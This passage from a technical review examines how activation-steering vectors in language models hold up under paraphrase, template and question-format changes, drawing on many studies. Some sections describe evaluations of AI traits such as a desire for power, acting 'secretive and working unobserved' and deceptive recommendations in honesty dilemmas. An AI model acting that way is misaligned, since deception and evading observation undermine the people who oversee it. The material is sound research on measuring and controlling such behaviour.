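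The first-order formula is only a rough approximation in this example. It gives a gain of $2q(1-q)$, which is 0.50 for the prompt that starts at 0.50 and 0.02 for the prompt that starts at 0.01. The true gains are 0.38 and 0.06. The baseline $q$ enters the formula twice, because capacity is also proportional to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ in this case. A baseline near 0 or 1 can therefore cause both low capacity and low responsiveness.

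Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that steering often does add a roughly constant amount to the log-odds. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say statements typical of some persona, such as a psychopathic one, after showing it up to 128 answers in that persona. The log-odds of an answer that matched the persona followed

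$$a\alpha + b + \gamma N^{\kappa},$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of earlier answers and the other letters are fitted constants. The same $\alpha$ therefore produces the same shift however many answers come before the question. For steering strengths that they had left out of the fit, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The pattern broke down at large strengths, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

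They fitted the formula to averages over many questions, which can hide the effect on each question. Suppose a model refuses half of the questions with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.01, so the average is 0.50. Adding 2 to the log-odds for every question raises the average only to 0.53, and the log-odds calculated from these averages differ by only 0.14. A fair comparison of two wordings requires computing the log-odds for each question before averaging.

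The best steering strength may also depend on the context. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved for a simplified language model that as the strength grows, most words become more likely up to a peak and then less likely, and that the peak comes at different strengths in different contexts. Their study covered eleven models in total, and they observed the same rise and fall in real models. They also proved that when every token is steered with extreme strength, the output depends only on the steering vector. Two wordings of a prompt then give identical outputs, so agreement between wordings means little unless the model still answers the question.

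### Similar prompts with different outcomes

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* offers a geometric explanation of why prompts respond differently to the same steering vector. Each prompt has an axis, which is the line from its current activation to the activation of a fluent response expressing the concept. Ideally, steering would push the activation along this axis. A real steering vector is an average over many prompts, so it also has a part perpendicular to the axis.

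The hypothesis describes the perpendicular part by its position in a plane divided into sectors. In a sensitive sector, the perpendicular part contains more of the target concept than of all other concepts combined, and the target concept appears sooner. In other sectors, it appears later or not at all. The axis roughly indicates how much the perpendicular part matters for a prompt, but not which sector it is in. If a model encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis, and the same push can help or hinder depending on the mixture.

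The researchers tested the hypothesis on Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 concepts. They first gradually shrank the perpendicular part of the steering vector. When they kept more of it, the concept appeared at a lower steering strength, but the text also became incoherent sooner. They then tested whether prompts with similar axes needed similar steering strengths. Across pairs of prompts, the correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero.

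The missing correlation fits the hypothesis, but it also has simpler explanations. The strength at which a judge model first detects a concept is a noisy measure, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. Steering may also still be predictable in principle, since Shafran and Geva's factors use information about the later layers that the axis leaves out. None of the experiments used paraphrases. If the hypothesis is right, the same vector could affect two paraphrases differently even when their axes are nearly the same. Repeating the second experiment with reworded instructions would test this directly.

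### Whether steering recreates a state the model uses

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether steering puts a model into the state it reaches by itself when it performs a task. If it did, one could expect the later layers to handle that state as they normally do.

They began with an edit that does change such a state. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves in a puzzle and write down the position after each move. They then changed the activation at one written position to represent a different position, without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited position in 80% of cases in one puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had given the model a position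 to compute from and not just an answer.

Next they examined function vectors, which are steering vectors for tasks. To make one, they averaged the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with correct examples of a task. Qwen's task was to change verbs from present to past tense, and Llama's was to translate English into Spanish. In the test prompts, they shuffled the examples so that each word was paired with another word's answer. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the matching correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. They scored each of the other interventions by how far it moved the model towards the right answer compared with this reference.

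| Change to the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt, at one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |

Steering worked at the vector's usual strength, but the vector was far longer than the typical change that correct examples produce at that token and layer: 77 times as long in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. In Qwen, a random vector of the same length had about 18% of the reference effect, but three other vectors, made from related data or another task, had 61% to 67%, more than the intended vector. In Llama, no other vector had more than 9% of the reference effect.

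In a test relevant to changes of format, Shih and colleagues kept the task but remapped its output labels. The unsteered models followed the new labels, so their answers changed by $T$ in the earlier notation. The effect of steering did not reverse with the labels, and part of it stayed attached to the old label.

The study covers one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well at that layer. The researchers replaced only the last token's activation there, which could not have worked if the model stores task information across several tokens or forms it in later layers. Vectors for honesty or refusal may also be closer in size to natural changes in activations than these function vectors were.

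Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved more generally that, under their assumptions, the probability that any prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering is zero. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a model accepts only finitely many prompts up to a given length, while its activations can vary continuously, so even a tiny push will almost certainly miss all the natural activations. The theorem puts no lower limit on the distance between the steered activation and natural ones, which is what matters for the later layers.

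### Adapting the push to the context

One response to all this variation is to keep the direction and adjust the strength. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compute the strength from the activation itself:

$$h' = h + (u \cdot h + u_0)\,v.$$

They learn the vector $u$ and the number $u_0$ separately for each layer, from about ten examples of the desired output. With difference-in-means vectors, average accuracy over 11 tasks was 1.6 to 13.2 percentage points higher than with a fixed strength across the four models they tested. With their default vectors, which come from a different kind of probe, the gain was 34 points for step-by-step reasoning but only 1.5 for positive sentiment.

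Some of this gain may be unrelated to context, because the fixed method used one strength for all layers, while the new one learned a separate rule for each layer. The direction also mattered less than one might expect, since random directions with learned strengths reached an average accuracy of 72% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 32% at a fixed strength.

Adaptive strength also makes it harder for steering to commute with a change of input. Even if $Av = v$, steering before the change and steering after it now agree for every activation only if $A^{\top}u = u$ and $u \cdot b = 0$, the same conditions under which a change of input leaves a score unchanged. A pure offset, which is harmless to ordinary additive steering, now changes the strength by $u \cdot b$. This would help if the reworded prompt needed a stronger push, but the method does not guarantee that the strength changes in the right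 direction. The 11 tasks measure success on new prompts, not agreement between two versions of one prompt.

*IDEEA* (2026) varies the direction instead. It sorts example activations into clusters with and without the concept, pairs them, and steers each input along the direction for its nearest cluster. Two paraphrases nearest to different clusters would then receive different vectors.

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) replaces the fixed vector with small additions to the four matrices that each attention layer uses to compare tokens and move information between them. The additions are trained on many concepts at once to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. They stay fixed after training, but their effect on an activation depends on the surrounding text because attention also depends on it.

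They tested the method on six models without retraining it for each benchmark. It beat prompting in every model on AxBench, which scores responses from 0 to 2 for expressing a concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The combined score rose from 1.05 to 1.51 in Gemma-2-2B but only from 1.53 to 1.59 in Qwen3-4B. The method also controlled the language of the response better than the best earlier method, but the two differed little on personality traits.

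Jafari and colleagues then compared the average change in activations for each of 150 concepts with that concept's difference-in-means vector. The two matched best for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, and less well for concepts such as how to frame an argument. A single vector may therefore be adequate for some concepts but too simple for others.

MetaSteer uses the same additions for every concept, including concepts absent from its training, so the model presumably has to get the concept from its input. The result may then depend on how the user describes the concept, as it does with prompting. The benchmarks don't compare reworded versions of the same instruction, so we can't tell whether an effect that adapts to context makes the results more or less consistent when the wording changes.

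## Paraphrase and changes to the surrounding prompt

Until 2024, researchers mostly tested steering vectors on prompts like the ones they had used to compute them. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) also tested vectors after changing the user's message or the system prompt, the instructions a chat model reads before a conversation.

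One study steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of which test for a trait such as a desire for power. One question asks whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", with "No" as option A and "Yes" as option B. The researchers computed each steering vector as the difference between the mean activations at the answer letter for answers that show the trait and answers that don't, randomising which letter showed the trait. They then added the vector at the last token of the prompt in one middle layer.

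To measure the effect, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the trait. If only those two answers count, this difference is the log-odds of the trait. They measured it at seven steering strengths $\alpha$ from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line and called its slope steerability. A slope of 2 means that raising $\alpha$ by 1 adds 2 to the log-odds. The slope doesn't include the line's height at $\alpha = 0$, so it doesn't depend directly on how likely the trait was before steering.

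### Questions that steering pushes the wrong way

The average slope hid large differences between questions. For every trait, the vector pushed the model's answers to some questions away from the trait it was meant to promote, and in several datasets this happened on almost half the questions. These questions had the same form as the ones used to build the vector, so steering failed on them even without any change of wording.

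The answer labels were part of the cause. In some datasets, the vector worked much better when the trait answer was A, and in others when it was B. When the answers were "Yes" and "No", it more often worked better when the trait answer was "Yes", though this also varied. Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias. It differs from an ordinary preference for one letter, which would shift the whole line without changing its slope.

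Suppose each unit of steering strength adds 1 to the log-odds of the trait answer and 1.5 to the log-odds of A over B. The slope is then 2.5 when the trait answer is A and −0.5 when it is B. Steering makes the trait answer less likely on half of the questions, even though the average slope of 1 looks like a modest success. In some datasets, the slopes did fall into two clusters, one of them sometimes negative. In others, the labels explained little of the variation, most of which remains unexplained.

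Randomising the letters should cancel any bias towards one letter in the vector. But the later layers can still respond to the rest of the vector by making one letter more likely, and the observed bias suggests that they do. Tan and colleagues compared different questions, not the same question with its options in both orders, but they assigned the letters at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Swapping two options doesn't change a question's meaning, but it can apparently reverse the effect of steering.

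### Adding an instruction is not a paraphrase

Tan and colleagues changed the surrounding prompt by adding a sentence that told the model to show or not show the trait, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." They put the sentence either in the system prompt or before the question, and tested vectors from one setting in another.

Traits that were easy to steer in the usual setting were mostly still easy to steer after the change. Across datasets, the rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Slopes were lower on average after the change, especially for Qwen. Rank correlations don't measure this drop, since they would equal 1 even if every slope had halved.

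They therefore also divided the slope of the transferred vector by the slope of a vector computed under the new prompt:

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, D_B)}{s(v_B, D_B)}.$$

Here $v_A$ comes from prompt setting $A$, $v_B$ comes from setting $B$, and both steer the model's answers to the questions $D_B$ in setting $B$. The vectors have equal lengths, so the ratio compares their directions. A ratio of 1 means that recomputing the vector in $B$ would not improve steering there. Steering could still be weaker in $B$ than in $A$, because the ratio would be 1 even if both vectors were equally weak in $B$.

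Vectors tended to transfer better between settings in which the unsteered model gave similar answers, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between the difference in unsteered answers and the ratio was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. That difference correlated more strongly with the cosine similarity between the vectors, at −0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen. So a prompt that changes the model's behavior also tends to change the vector extracted with that prompt.

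None of the study's prompt changes is a rephrasing, although Braun cites it for the claim that steering often generalises poorly to "minor rephrasing". Steering vectors might keep their effect better under paraphrase than they did under these prompts, because a paraphrase usually changes a model's behaviour less than an instruction to behave differently does. An added instruction may also justify a different answer, in which case the effect of steering need not stay the same.

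*FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) is a set of stress tests for steering that are supposed to leave the underlying task unchanged. Some of them change only the response template or translate the questions into Chinese, while others add competing objectives to the prompt. Only the tests that change the form are relevant to whether steering works the same way when the meaning is preserved, so a single score for all of them would be hard to interpret.

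### Subtracting the change that happens without steering

Since a paraphrase can change a model's answers even without steering, a fair test needs four measurements, with and without steering on each wording. If $m(x, \alpha)$ is the log-odds of the target answer to prompt $x$ at steering strength $\alpha$, the quantity of interest is

$$\big[m(gx, \alpha) - m(gx, 0)\big] - \big[m(x, \alpha) - m(x, 0)\big].$$

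It is zero when steering has the same effect on both wordings. Suppose an honesty vector has these effects on one question:

| Wording | Probability of an honest answer, unsteered | Steered | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.0 |

The vector has less effect on the paraphrase, but the paraphrase itself made the model more honest, so the steered answers alone make the vector look more effective there. Tan and colleagues avoid this mistake by using a slope that measures only the change due to steering.

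The unsteered baseline matters especially for honesty. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave language models dilemmas in which honesty requires giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise. The model recommends either the honest or the deceptive option. The researchers tested six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families without steering, first on the original dilemmas and then on paraphrases. Paraphrasing changed few of the honest recommendations but made a substantial share of the deceptive ones honest.

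They suggest this happens because deceptive answers occupy smaller and less stable regions of activation space, and they support the idea with other experiments, such as adding noise to activations. However, base rates alone would produce some asymmetry. The models favoured honesty in about 80% of cases when they answered immediately, which is about four honest answers for every deceptive one. If the original wording is one of many equally good wordings, switches from honest to deceptive should be about as common as switches the other way. A deceptive answer would then be about four times as likely to flip as an honest one, regardless of the geometry of activation space.

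This can bias tests of honesty vectors. A researcher who selects questions that a model answered deceptively, paraphrases them and then steers the model will see many honest answers that the vector did not cause. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the questions without looking at the answers, and can find out how large it would have been by measuring the model's unsteered answers to the paraphrases.

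The effects of option order and random sampling can also be mistaken for effects of wording. Yuan and colleagues' paraphrases changed the order of the two options, and the models tended to choose whichever option came last. Deceptive answers also flipped more often than honest ones when the researchers sampled new reasoning for an unchanged prompt. A test that samples its answers should therefore repeat the original wording too, to measure how many flips are due to chance.

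The paraphrases need checking too. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which studied model decisions without steering, used one language model to reword 285 prompts and two others to judge each result independently. The judges checked that the new version kept the original meaning and all the constraints of the task, was in natural English and differed substantially in wording. This left 262 prompts. The check on wording matters because a steering vector is unlikely to fail on a paraphrase that is nearly identical to the original.

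### Steering when the prompt is reworded

Direct tests of steering under paraphrase seem to be rare. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest one in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They asked models whether short logical arguments were valid. Models often accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, or reject a valid one because its conclusion is absurd. To counter this, they took the difference in mean activations between questions the model answered correctly and those it got wrong, and added it at the last token.

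They measured the bias as the average gap in accuracy between believable and unbelievable arguments and between valid and invalid ones. These are the results with the original instructions and the best steering strength for each of the three models that they later tested with reworded instructions:

| Model | Accuracy, unsteered → steered | Bias, unsteered → steered | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
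| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 | −1.5 |

The paraphrase test used the vectors from the original instructions. GPT-4.5 wrote alternative instructions, and one was picked at random for each question. The alternatives differ in wording, layout and the phrase just before the answer, where the vector acts, but the logical arguments stayed the same. Steering still reduced the bias in all three models, with some added noise. However, the best steering strength $\alpha$ changed, so a value tuned on the original instructions would not have given the best result on the new ones.

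These results appear only as graphs, which include the unsteered baseline ($\alpha = 0$). The main score is accuracy divided by bias, which exaggerates small differences when the bias is close to zero. For Qwen, an increase in bias from 1 point to 2 would halve the score. Picking the instructions at random could also hide one bad template among several good ones.

The vector may also have been an easy case. In a closer look at two other models, Valentino and colleagues found that negative strengths improved accuracy on valid arguments and positive strengths improved it on invalid ones. This suggests that the vector partly shifts the answer between the words "valid" and "invalid". Such a shift might persist under new instructions more easily than a change in something like honesty.

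Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, ran a larger set of paraphrase tests on models that write code. They tried to change which function a model writes, for example from one that adds the digits of a number to one that multiplies them. They edited the keys and values, the stored vectors that let attention use earlier tokens, rather than the residual stream. In most of the paraphrase tests, the model no longer had access to the task description, so it had to rely on the edited vectors. An edit counted as successful if the resulting program passed its tests.

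In the main experiments, the prompts used to compute an edit and the prompt that received it described the task in exactly the same words, which the researchers say probably helped. This is especially true when the programming language is also the same. Write $Z(f, w)$ for the stored vectors when the prompt describes function $f$ in wording $w$. An edit from function $f$ to function $f^*$ then gives

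$$Z(f, w) + \big[Z(f^*, w) - Z(f, w)\big] = Z(f^*, w),$$

which is exactly the state that the model would have reached if the prompt had asked for $f^*$. Success here says little about steering. If the edit comes from another wording $w'$, the result equals $Z(f^*, w)$ only when the difference between the two functions is the same in both wordings, which is the condition $Av = v$.

Christensen and colleagues tested this by computing edits from some phrasings and applying them to prompts with a held-out phrasing. Most edits still worked, but less often. The drop was largest for edits computed in the same programming language, as expected from the equation. Averaging an edit over three or four phrasings seemed to reduce the loss. The success rates appear only in a graph. They conclude that the models' internal state is not perfectly invariant to wording.

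They do give numbers for a harder test, in which they applied each edit, such as one that squares the result, to a function, programming language and wording that it had not come from. The edit produced a correct program in 111 of 160 cases for RWKV7-13.3B, 88 for Qwen3.6-27B, 71 for Gemma-4-26B and 48 for Gemma-4-31B. Random edits and edits for the wrong change never produced a correct program. In RWKV, 48 of the 49 failures still showed the intended change in some incorrect form. Since the function, language and wording all changed together, we can't tell how many failures were due to wording.

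### Rewording the examples behind the vector

A vector may also depend on the wording of the prompts that produced it. This risk should be greatest for a vector from a single prompt, since nothing averages out that prompt's peculiarities.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) includes a small test of this, using 30 prompts to Gemma-2-2B. For each prompt, the researchers optimised a piece of text to append so that it would have the effect of a steering vector. They then made a vector from the change this text caused in the activations. At twice the natural strength, each prompt's own vector worked in 63% of cases, while the average of all 30 vectors worked in 80%. At the natural strength, the figures were 50% and 67%. The result favours averaging, even though each individual vector was made for its own prompt. But each gap is only five prompts, and the researchers tested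 the average on the same prompts they had used to make it.

When a vector is averaged over several prompts, the exact weight of each prompt matters little. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) gave less weight to the prompts whose effects varied most between questions, and the resulting vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the original. The questions had a larger influence than the prompts. However, reweighting a set of prompts is a milder change than writing new ones. Braun found that different types of extraction prompt can give different directions with similar effects.

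In *SteerVLM*, Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested their steering method with new variants of its prompts. The method steers LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text, towards one statement and away from another, such as "Bright colors are energizing" and "Bright colors are overwhelming". A small trained network computes the steering for each token from the activations for both statements, so there is no fixed vector. The researchers took three pairs of statements, had GPT-4o write five variants of each, and had a judge model score the steered image descriptions from 0 to 1.

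| Original pair | Original score | Scores of the five variants |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteering: fulfilling or an obligation | 0.63 | 0.54, 0.61, 0.63, 0.63, 0.72 |
| Bright colours: energising or overwhelming | 0.84 | 0.67, 0.825, 0.835, 0.835, 0.865 |
| House plants: many or few | 0.69 | 0.67, 0.685, 0.705, 0.715, 0.79 |

Eleven of the 15 variants scored within 0.025 of the original, and the other four differed by 0.09 to 0.17. The lowest score for bright colours came from a pair about feeling "awake" and "chaotic", which is barely a paraphrase. Several other variants also change the meaning; for example, "Bold tones are nice" no longer mentions energy.

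The scoring may make the results look more stable than they are. The judge awards a point for each of ten criteria, and about six of them, such as clarity and not inventing details, have little to do with the target statement. A good description with no trace of steering could score around 0.6. Siyakumar and colleagues give no unsteered score for these pairs, so readers can't subtract that baseline. The experiment also changed the prompts that define the steering, not the user's input, so it tests whether two descriptions of a concept produce similar steering.

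### Moving writing preferences to a new task

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, ran a harder test, in which the task itself changed. They computed vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as rhetorical questions, emojis and a formal tone, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using answers to general questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. They then applied the vectors while the models summarised documents and wrote emails based on those documents.

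Many vectors had quite different effects on the new tasks. In both models, the vectors for addressing the reader as "you" and for organising text under headers transferred poorly, while the one for writing in the style of a tweet became much more effective. More preferences weakened in summaries than in emails. The researchers suggest this is because summaries are usually impersonal, so a distinctive style is less natural in them.

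Summarising an article is a different request from answering a question about coffee, so these failures don't show that the vectors would fail under paraphrase. Part of any gap may also come from the judge or the scale, because GPT-4.1-mini scored the original answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2.

The choice of steering strength also favours the original questions. For each vector, Subbiah and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the strongest style on five sampled questions while keeping the text coherent. The best score on so few questions is probably partly due to chance, so it would tend to fall on new questions even if the task and wording stayed the same.

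Their measure of transfer is the score on the original questions minus the score on the new task. It doesn't subtract how strongly the unsteered model shows the style in each. A summary is short and may resemble a tweet even without steering, which could explain why that vector appeared to improve. To isolate the effect of wording, one would have to paraphrase the original questions, keep the judge and steering strength fixed, and score the unsteered answers to both versions.

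## Question format and prompt template

Turning an open question into multiple choice changes both the wording of the prompt and the answer the model has to give. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether steering still works after this change, using simple relations between words, such as a word and its opposite.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

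An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each adds its output to the residual stream. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of a few heads that affect how well the model performs a task.

To find these heads, Opiełka and colleagues used prompts that give a few examples of a relation and end with a new word. One prompt might pair "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then end with "clean". In a corrupted version, "house" is paired with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", so the examples no longer indicate that the answer should be "dirty". They replaced one head's output on the corrupted prompt with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of "dirty" rose. They repeated this for every head and kept those with the largest average rise.

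A concept vector is the same kind of sum over different heads. Each head was scored by recording its output on all the prompts and computing the cosine similarity of every pair, about 550,000 pairs in all. A head scored highly if prompts with the same relation had more similar outputs than prompts with different relations, whatever their format. The score does not measure whether the head affects the answer.

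The seven relations were opposites, synonyms, categories (apple, fruit), causes and effects (rain, wet), translations, past tenses, and plurals. Each appeared in open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each combination had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

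The two methods selected mostly different heads, though in similar layers. In all four models, their top five heads had none in common, and their top 20 had at most four. Their top 100 had between 6 and 39 in common, depending on the model. In the smaller Llama model, which has 1,024 heads, the overlap was 28, compared with about ten expected for two random sets of 100.

### Why the function vectors are nearly perpendicular

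Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In the larger Llama model, function vectors clustered by question type, with an average cosine of 0.90 within a cluster. Concept vectors clustered mainly by relation, though they also varied somewhat with question type (0.55). Some of their consistency across question types is expected, because the researchers chose the heads for it. The multiple-choice function vectors still formed their own cluster when the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter.

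The cosines alone don't establish Opiełka and colleagues' conclusion that function vectors represent something like "opposites in multiple-choice format", with no common direction for opposites that a linear method could find. These vectors are plain averages, so they keep any offset that a format adds to all activations, which a difference in means would cancel. Suppose each relation contributes a vector of length 1, each format contributes one of length 3, and all are perpendicular. Two relations in the same format then have a cosine of 0.9, and one relation in two formats has a cosine of 0.1. That is close to the observed pattern, even though the relation contributes the same vector in every format. Subtracting each format's average over the seven relations would remove the offset and show whether a common direction remains.

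In one control experiment, attention-head outputs from intact prompts in one format were inserted into corrupted prompts in another. Outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer to open English questions by up to 0.23, which suggests that they contain the relation in a form the model can use to answer open questions. Inserting outputs from open questions into multiple-choice prompts had an effect of at most 0.02.

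This experiment again identified heads from the function-vector list and none from the concept-vector list. The researchers infer that the function-vector heads drive task performance in every format. The evidence is weak for multiple choice, because no single head from another format had much effect there.

### Steering "salty" towards "sweet"

To test steering, the researchers wrote prompts that mix two tasks. Each prompt contains examples of one relation, such as opposites, and examples of English words translated into French, then gives a new English word. The models tend to translate it. The researchers added a vector for the other relation at the last token and measured how much the probability of the intended answer rose.

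For the word "salty", the larger Llama model gave a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and only 2% to "sweet". These are the tokens whose probability rose most when they added a vector for opposites, in percentage points:

| Prompts behind the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
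| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice, English | "(" +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

"Su" and "dou" begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", so the function vector from French prompts made the model give an opposite, but in French. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model begin with a bracket, as answers such as "(d)" do in those prompts, even though the question had no options.

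The steering strength may have made this worse. For this model, the researchers added the summed outputs of five heads at ten times their natural size, which also multiplied the format's contribution by ten. When they inserted multiple-choice outputs at their natural size, the model moved towards the right English answers.

The language effect seems to be general rather than specific to French. In the two larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French answers almost as much as function vectors from French prompts did. This did not happen in the smaller models or with concept vectors.

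In a version of the test with Spanish words and Spanish-to-English translations, a concept vector from English prompts moved the model from "vivo" (alive) towards "muerto" (dead), without forcing an English answer. So the vector strengthened the antonym relation while the prompt determined the language, as one would want from a steering vector that works the same way after translation.

Concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors when the steered prompt had the same format as the prompts used to extract the vectors. They also had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they can strengthen a task that is already in the prompt but can't introduce one. This limits their use for controlling a model, since people often steer to get behaviour that the prompt doesn't ask for.

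The weakness also makes the main measure of consistency harder to interpret. The researchers compared the model's word probabilities after steering with vectors from different formats, and found smaller differences for concept vectors. But vectors with no effect would score perfectly on this measure. The "salty" example is more convincing because concept vectors from all three formats had large effects. But it is a favourable case, since the researchers tuned the steering strength and the number of heads on prompts about opposites.

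### Changes of template within open-ended questions

Function vectors do much better when the template changes but the question stays open-ended. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks, such as "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =" and "What is the antonym of X?". Each vector was the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them, in the same template. These are some of the results for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B:

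| Task | Accuracy, same template | Accuracy, other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Plurals | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |

Across six models, a steering vector worked as well on templates of a different style as on templates of the same style. How well a vector transferred to other templates depended mainly on how well it worked on its own template (correlations of 0.80 to 0.93). The cosine similarity between two templates' vectors barely helped predict transfer once the task was known.

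The results of Nadaf and of Opiełka and colleagues are compatible. Nadaf's subtraction cancels much of what a template adds to every activation, and none of Nadaf's templates turns a question into multiple choice. Nadaf's test was also easier in two ways. First, Nadaf reports the best accuracy over all layers and steering strengths, which shows that some setting works on a new template but not that the old setting still does. Second, every template names the task, so the vector may only have to make the model give a short answer. Consistent with this, steering worked best on tasks that the unsteered model already did well.

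A prompt can present the same task through examples or instructions. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) concluded that these two formats do not. They made function vectors from each and found that the two kinds came from different, partly overlapping sets of attention heads. Using both kinds together had benefits that neither had alone.

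### Seven prompt types for the same trait

Braun made a similar comparison for traits such as a desire for power, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of two-option questions. The vectors came from seven types of prompt, covering every combination of one or more of three elements: an instruction to show or avoid the trait, five worked examples, and an answer already filled in. Braun computed a vector from 250 pairs of prompts for each type and dataset, and tested all the vectors on 500 plain questions per dataset. An earlier version of the comparison appeared in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025).

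Vectors for the same trait had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on which prompt types were compared. Every type still moved the average answer towards the trait, and none was clearly better than the others. But each type also moved answers away from the trait on 29% to 43% of the questions.

Vectors with similar average effects can still work on different questions. A trait that was easy to steer with one prompt type was usually easy to steer with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. Correlations across individual questions were much more mixed. The effects of the vector from worked examples alone were negatively correlated with those of several others, so it tended to work on questions where they failed.

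Braun concludes that steering is unreliable mainly because of how the model encodes a trait, and that better prompts can't fix it. This is plausible for the seven prompt types in the study, but the test questions always had the same format, which may have favoured vectors from prompts in that format. The experiment shows that vectors from many formats work on one format, but it didn't test whether a single vector works on many.

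Agreement between examples may not mean that a vector is good. When prompts had an instruction and no filled-in answer, ten pairs gave nearly the same vector as the full set, but these vectors steered no better than the rest. Every pair contrasts the same two instructions, so the differences within pairs may agree partly because they all contain the wording of those instructions.

### Which token the vector comes from

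The lowest cosines were between vectors from different token positions. When the prompt included an answer, Braun recorded the activation at the answer token, such as "A". Otherwise, he recorded it at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Cosines were at least 0.25 among vectors from answer tokens and at least 0.32 among vectors from the end of the prompt, so the value of 0.07 must come from a pair that mixes the two. At the answer token, the model predicts what follows the letter, usually a closing bracket.

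In chat models, the prompt template also affects which token a vector is extracted from. The software wraps the user's message in extra tokens that mark where it begins and ends and where the model's reply starts, so the "last token of the prompt" is usually part of the template and not a word that the user wrote. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* notes that the number of these extra tokens differs between models, which can change the best position for extracting a vector.

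A steering vector taken from a template token after the user's message should depend less on the message's last word. One paraphrase of a request may end in "shirt?" and another in "please.", but the template tokens that follow are identical, and attention lets them draw on the whole message. However, the same position can hold a different kind of token under another template. The third token from the end could be the end-of-message marker in one model and the user's final word in another. Removing the template also removes the token that the vector came from. Before attributing a failure to the concept direction, one should check that both runs used corresponding tokens.

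### How dissimilar directions can steer alike

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that some components of a steering vector have no effect on later layers, which explains how two vectors can have a low cosine and the same effect. Suppose two vectors share the same effective part, and their remaining parts are ineffective and unrelated to each other. If the effective part makes up a fraction $f$ of each vector's length, their cosine is $f^2$. A cosine of 0.07 therefore corresponds to $f = 0.26$.

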